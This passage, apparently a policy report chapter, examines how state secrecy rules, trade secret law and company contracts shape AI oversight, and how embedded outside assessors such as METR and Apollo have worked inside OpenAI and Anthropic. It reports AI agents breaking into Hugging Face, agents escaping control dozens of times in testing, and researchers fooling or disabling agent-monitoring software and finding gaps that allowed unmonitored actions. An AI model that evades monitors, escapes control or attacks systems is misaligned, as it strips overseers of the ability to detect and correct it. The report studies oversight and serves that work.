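Most of the overseers described so far handled state secrets, which officials classify under published rules. AI companies protect theirs through trade secret law and private contracts. This difference determines what an overseer can do when the owner of the information objects to publication.

### Who may declare something secret

In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classification. It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can classify information only if they expect that its release could damage national security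 and can describe the damage. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons or intelligence methods, and the government must own, produce or control it. Officials therefore can't normally classify a company's own test results just because they find them alarming.

A company can keep information secret without anyone's permission. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because competitors don't know it. A judge checks this only if there is a lawsuit. The order bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but the act has no similar ban. An embarrassing test result might still not qualify, because competitors would gain little from it, but a record of failed training methods probably would, since it could save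 them money.

Nondisclosure contracts can cover far more than trade secrets. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat as confidential anything an outside tester learns about the company through the work, as well as the tester's own results and the terms of the agreement. Contracts can also include a limit similar to the state's ban on using classification to hide embarrassment. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask the evaluator Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit exists only because the two sides agreed to it.

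### How long it lasts and who can overrule it

An official who classifies a document must set a date or event for its declassification. If the official can't name one, the limit is normally ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material, and some kinds of secret can stay classified longer. The Federation of American Scientists singled out the principle in the US executive order on classification that "No information may remain classified indefinitely". Such limits would help little with AI oversight, because a model may be obsolete within a year or two.

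Trade secret protection has no fixed end date. Coca-Cola, for example, has protected its recipe for more than a century. But the protection ends once the information becomes public, and it does not stop a competitor from discovering the information independently. OpenAI's contract excerpts limit confidentiality to two years, except for trade secrets, which the tester must protect for as long as they qualify.

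Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document. If the agency refuses to release it, the requester can eventually appeal to the panel whose decisions Aftergood counted, which often overruled the agencies. The 2009 order also removed the veto over the panel that President Bush had given the intelligence agencies in 2003. The president can overrule both the agencies and the panel. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reports that President Trump extended this power to his acting intelligence director, and that a former official feared the result could expose hacking tools or get people killed. Overriding secrecy can expose a scandal, but it can also expose an informant, and presidents may choose to release only the documents that suit them.

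No such panel exists for company secrets, and a journalist who wants a private company's records usually has nobody to appeal to. But the company can publish them whenever it likes, unless it has promised a partner that it won't. A legislature can also require publication, and a judge can make a company produce trade secrets in a lawsuit, usually under an order that keeps them from the public.

Lawmakers who want an AI overseer to publish should write the publication rules before it starts collecting documents. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it breaks an explicit promise to keep the company's data secret. A company that submits data knowing the law allows publication has no such claim.

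### What happens to someone who tells

An official who leaks classified information can lose their clearance and job. Under the Espionage Act, disclosing national defence information can also bring up to ten years in prison for each offence, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. The ban on classifying evidence of lawbreaking does not protect an official who leaks such evidence.

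Stealing a trade secret is a crime too, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. But in an ordinary case prosecutors have to show, among other things, that the thief meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret. Somebody who warns the public about a dangerous model is much more likely to be fired or sued than imprisoned.

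The 2016 act also gives people immunity under trade secret law if they report a suspected violation of law, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer. Employers who don't mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements lose the right to some damages. The immunity has two serious gaps for AI. It covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a dangerous experiment may be legal. It also doesn't cover telling a newspaper or an outside evaluator.

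California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the first gap. It bars AI developers from punishing staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the developer has broken no law. This protection does not cover conversations with outside evaluators.

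### Company secrets in government files

A company's information becomes a government record when an agency obtains it, so the public can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential business information, but for decades many courts applied the exemption only if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Three justices would also have required some genuine harm from disclosure. Under a separate 2016 amendment, agencies may withhold records only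 if they foresee harm, but lower courts disagree about how much that requirement adds.

If an AI company routinely keeps its safety tests private and an agency promises secrecy, the company can share them with the agency at little risk of publication. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, so the agency may learn much more while the public learns nothing. Federal employees who reveal such business secrets without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year. A public AI overseer would need a statute that expressly allows it to publish its findings.

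### What a private reviewer lacks

The CIA could cut passages from the Senate committee's report because classification law and the committee's own promise gave the agency the right to review it before publication. A company gets the same power over a private reviewer's report through their contract alone. The reviewer can ask for better terms or refuse the job, but it has no legal right to see a document the company wants to withhold.

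An attorney general does have such a right. In late September, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state was investigating a July attack in which OpenAI's experimental AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The subpoena does not seem to have produced much. The state sued OpenAI in November, and according to *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), the complaint describes the company's response as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively and published a detailed technical report. If the complaint is right, the state can still ask a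 judge to enforce its demand, whereas a private reviewer who received the same papers could only complain or withdraw.

### Information that is dangerous whoever owns it

Some AI secrets differ from ordinary business property because they would be dangerous in public even if their owner were happy to share them. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The same concern applies to methods for attacking unrepaired software and to laboratory instructions that would help someone make a virus more dangerous.

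The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. No comparable general rule covers AI, and companies may publish the weights of their own models, and several do.

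*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and evaluators' access that continues after the work has ended. Google supported the project, and AI companies have an interest in stressing such risks, but the list is sensible and the paper favours access with controls, such as time limits and giving each evaluator only what the task needs.

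The risk that information could help someone cause harm is a legitimate third ground for secrecy, alongside national security and commercial value. It is a strong reason not to publish the information, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a cleared overseer with a secure room. It also rarely justifies withholding the conclusion, because a company can disclose that its model gave correct instructions for a dangerous experiment without publishing the instructions.

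Companies often have more than one motive for withholding something. The table gives what seems to be the main reason in five cases.

| Information withheld | Main reason for secrecy | What could usually be public |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a leading model | Hazard, though they are also very valuable | How the company protects them |
| Laboratory steps a model gave for making a virus more dangerous | Hazard | The model's score compared with that of human experts |
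| The design of a new type of model | Commercial value | Whether the design makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor |
| The questions in a government's classified test of hacking ability | National security | Whether the model passed the threshold for concern |
| The number of times AI agents escaped from a test | Fear of embarrassment or lawsuits | The number |

The third case is the hardest, because a design can be worth billions and also determine whether anyone can supervise the model. The last looks easy if the company publishes only a count of escapes, but a full description of one might reveal a security hole that the victim has not repaired. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered the state's detailed questions about those incidents.

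Companies do not always separate these grounds when they give reasons for withholding information. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Security risks fall under hazard, and IP protection falls under commercial value. Technical infeasibility is not a reason for secrecy, and an assessor should ask for evidence of it.

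### Redactions under SB 53

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect:

- their trade secrets;
- their cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

They may also redact whatever another law obliges them to withhold. Embarrassment is not on the list.

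A developer that redacts something must keep the unredacted text for five years. It must also describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. This disclosure requirement is better than the treatment of the Senate's report on the CIA, where, according to Rockefeller, the White House wanted some of the redaction marks themselves removed.

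How much readers learn depends on how the company describes what it removed. They can judge the reason for a redaction if the company writes that it cut two paragraphs on how it detects agents that switch off their monitoring, because the details would help an attacker, but not if it writes only "trade secrets". The developer first decides which redactions are necessary, and SB 53 has no appeals panel. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was improper.

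### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI enforced its confidentiality rules against three of its own safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. The three had been arguing for designs that keep this reasoning readable.

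OpenAI began a leak investigation, and security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

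OpenAI says it fired the employees for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that each employee had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

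Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contacts with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

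Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email and that she had asked the company to remove her access to it. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, and there is no publicly known lawsuit by the three or independent finding about their dismissals. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can use an unapproved channel while doing assigned work. Unlike a government prosecuting a leaker, OpenAI did not have to prove its case to a court before dismissing its staff, and outsiders still cannot tell what information it believes the three mishandled.

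The dismissals may make evaluators' work harder, whether the company or the researchers are right. Wang said she feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* calls this a key early test. The request is reasonable under either account, because clear rules would protect honest employees and make it easier for the company to prove a real breach.

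### When governments classify part of an evaluation

Some AI evaluations are already partly classified. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, Anthropic stated that it did not publish the results and that the agency gave it only high-level metrics and guidance, not the detailed findings.

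An executive order of 2 June 2026 extended the idea to hacking by telling agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The NSA decides which models are capable enough to become "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the government's access is subject to confidentiality and intellectual property rules. The government's findings about one model could therefore contain both state and company secrets.

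Hiding the questions in such a test makes sense because they could reveal which weaknesses the government knows about, and a developer could train its model to answer them. But once the results are classified too, the company can no longer publish them by waiving its own confidentiality. Outside evaluators would need clearances to check them, and a careless disclosure could lead to prosecution instead of a lawsuit. The public would gain some protections it lacks against a company, including the ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment and the right to request declassification.

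## Outside assessors inside AI companies

AI companies have let outsiders test their models for years, usually by giving them access before release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), for example, includes OpenAI's statement that METR, Apollo Research and other groups had tested early versions of its o3 model. Such tests can show how a model responds to outsiders' questions, but they reveal much less about how the company trains the model or how its own staff use and monitor it.

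An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to non-public models, data or staff. In 2026 some companies began to give evaluators more access. METR took part in most of the best-documented arrangements, and the terms it worked under changed considerably in little more than a year.

### A review that needed OpenAI's approval

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone could download. Its researchers trained the model to be more dangerous so they could find out how much help a malicious user could get from it. METR reviewed their methods and made 17 recommendations. It published a summary that October under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve it.

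OpenAI also limited the review by considering only recommendations that improved the tests, concerned catastrophic risk and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked from an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on a different model.

METR wrote that its conclusions were the same after OpenAI's review, but OpenAI asked it to remove one passage. METR had urged the company to explain how it decides that a model has reached its "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it did not share. The deleted passage compared what the published paper and the earlier draft said on this subject, and OpenAI considered drafts confidential.

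Draft confidentiality, a normal business rule, led here to the deletion of evidence about the only one of METR's six urgent recommendations that METR thought OpenAI had not fully followed. METR described the deletion in a footnote, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

### Four companies, one public report

METR had much more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. None of the four participating companies had a right to approve the report. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR first wrote a private report for each company, then sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

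METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four competitors on safety or capabilities. That probably made it easier to recruit them, since none had to fear being ranked last. But readers could not find out which company supervised its AI agents least carefully.

Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who had spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR concluded that current models, which reason in readable text, would find it very hard to defeat the monitors this way. An evaluator who could only send questions to a finished model could not have run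 this test.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The team had far more material than three people could read in that time. In its August report, the team acknowledged that it "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident.

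The Senate committee needed years with the CIA's records to discover that the agency's claims of success did not match its own cables. Six days may be enough to reconstruct the main events of one attack, but an investigator in a hurry is much more likely to miss something that nobody mentioned. Readers of the report would then know no more about it than if the company had withheld it.

In a longer exercise at OpenAI that summer, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the company's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and issued their devices, which never left the building.

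They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI had good reason to hide the details of an attack that might still work elsewhere, but much less reason to hide whether it had cut anything. A few months earlier, METR had kept the right to disclose important redactions in its four-company report. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

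### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Anthropic promised to admit independent embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi quotes the announcement and some of the assessors' statements at length.

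| Assessor | Subject | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
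| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and repeat its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader study of the company's monitoring, but not on its scope.

The best-known terms are Apollo's. Its team of six will examine four claims:

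- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly undermining their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Someone reading a model's reasoning would be able to detect it.

In the initial stage, OpenAI will give Apollo unreleased models, training data, records of behaviour its monitors flagged, and access to some researchers. Apollo's reports will set out its methods and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. This disclosure is valuable because a narrow investigation can look complete if the assessor mentions only the questions it answered.

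OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish information based on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

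Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's records. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, and readers would learn that something about the monitoring remained unresolved.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But a request for attestation reveals to OpenAI what someone has said, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who said it. After the October dismissals, other employees have good reason to be careful.

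### What OpenAI can veto

Press accounts give different impressions of how much control OpenAI has. Mother Jones complains that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. But Apollo's terms rule out redactions that merely hide bad news, and they let Apollo explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. OpenAI has a great deal of control over what the assessors see. In many cases it approves their team members and the employees they interview, and it can withhold some information from Apollo. It has less control over what Apollo concludes from the evidence. But even an assessor with full freedom to publish can't report a failure it never saw, so control over access can have some of the effect of a veto.

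The word "request" in Apollo's terms also leaves it unclear who decides if OpenAI asks for a redaction and Apollo thinks the passage isn't confidential. News coverage doesn't establish who pays the assessors, how long OpenAI may delay a report, or whether assessors must observe a cooling-off period before taking a job at OpenAI.

Not all four organisations have Apollo's protections. Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models, which may include OpenAI's most capable ones. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but helping a company debug its models is different from telling the public whether they are safe.

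### The argument over employee-like access

Many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She argued that employees help outsiders find blind spots.

The Senate committee's experience supports her point about the messages. It learned only from internal messages that some CIA officers knew the agency's public claims were wrong. Interviews with approved staff are a poor substitute because people write more candidly to colleagues than they speak to investigators.

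Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

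OpenAI told NPR in response that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and could get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

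The critics are correct that OpenAI has not yet kept its promise, even if the narrower projects turn out to be useful. Altman compared the assessors to employees, and an employee can normally talk to a colleague without first getting permission. OpenAI is right that a team studying a single training run doesn't need to read every message in the company. OpenAI may also learn from a pilot how to grant wider access safely.

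### Anthropic's promise and METR's assessment

Amodei has argued that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, according to *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in Financial Express. It is unclear which evaluators, if any, Anthropic has admitted under its September promise. The closest example is an assessment by METR, but it began before the promise, and Anthropic describes it as separate.

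METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research by interviewing employees and analysing internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The estimate was uncertain, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range from 1.3 to three times.

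uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report, sets out the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and how far the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

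"We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR described.

The risk of helping other developers is a serious reason for secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions it explains. According to thezvi, the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI research down. Readers wondering whether the acceleration will continue would probably look at that analysis first.

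McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement lends them some support, though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress. METR's criticism of Anthropic is better evidence that METR is independent. METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

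The public could not have reached that conclusion from Anthropic's report alone, and METR did not need Anthropic's consent to publish it. Under the terms of METR's gpt-oss review, OpenAI could have refused to approve a similar conclusion.

### What the accord and the law require

OpenAI says its programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, OpenAI agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for an external auditor as well as internal controls but is voluntary. It is unclear how independent the auditor must be or how much of an audit the public would see.

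California's SB 53 has fairly strict redaction rules but requires little regarding outside assessors. The largest developers must report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but they do not have to hire any, so a company could comply by reporting that it had used none.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. Signing is optional, but it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks for public summaries of safety reports only where these are needed to assess or reduce risk.

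### Proposed standards for assessors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, and at the highest they could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

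The paper recommends level 1, which it calls the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. It sets level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4, according to the paper, which suggests research to make them possible.

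OpenAI's embedded assessments and METR's work at Anthropic seem to fall between levels 1 and 2. The evaluators had, or will have, much deeper access than earlier testers, but each project covers only part of the company. A company could also still deceive its assessors. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it acknowledged assuming that the company was answering many questions in good faith. It did not think its methods would withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

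Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the companies they audit. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, and they have an interest in more demand for audits. They also know from experience which questions an assessor can't answer with limited access.

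*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It says the assessments should cover how companies monitor their AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. The paper also calls for a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. A six-week project is only a first step towards this standard, because a company can change its models or safeguards as soon as the assessors leave.

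In October METR proposed its own kind of alignment assessment, a broad survey of misalignment in a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones quotes its view that evaluators should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's agreed project was narrower than that proposal, so METR's findings from the project are not the results of the full survey.

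### The five questions

The table applies the questions from the opening section to the main arrangements. "Unknown" means that the answer is not clear from public accounts.

| Arrangement | What did the assessors see? | Who controlled publication? | Who could remove or defund them? | Did their statements hold up? | Did secrets leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's gpt-oss review | A draft, a data description and test transcripts | OpenAI approved the text | OpenAI controlled access | Untested | None known |
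| *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models and information from four companies | Companies controlled their confidential facts, METR the report | Any company could withdraw | Not properly tested | None known |
| Hugging Face investigation | Records of the attack, over six days on site | Unknown | OpenAI controlled access | Unknown | None known |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring test | Code, documents and some staff | OpenAI could redact without the groups disclosing it | OpenAI controlled access | OpenAI accepted the findings; its fixes are unverified | None known |
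| METR's Anthropic assessment | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic controlled the evidence, METR the conclusions | Anthropic controlled access | Anthropic partly agreed; otherwise untested | None known |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Selected models and data; approved staff in some cases | OpenAI can seek redactions from Apollo; partly unknown for the others | OpenAI controls access; funding unknown | Too early | None known |

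The attack on Hugging Face fits the *Frontier Risk Report*'s warning that AI agents inside companies could plausibly start small operations without permission. But the attack is a weak test of the report, because METR was describing agents from February and March, and the July attack probably involved newer ones. None of these arrangements has yet been tested by anything like the release of the CIA's cables, which let outsiders compare an official account with the underlying records.

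AI companies would find it hard to defund METR because it is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still depends on the companies for permission to see anything secret and for free use of their models, which it needs for its research.

Apollo's position is less clear. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* shows that Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only four months before the new agreement, so it may hope for further work from the company. But it has also declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that it is willing to withhold a verdict.

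Companies worry that embedded assessors could take secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report that CNA cites. No public evidence shows that any of these assessors has done so. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public AI models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. An assessor that works for several competing companies is an attractive target for thieves, so OpenAI's rule that devices stay on its premises is a sensible precaution.
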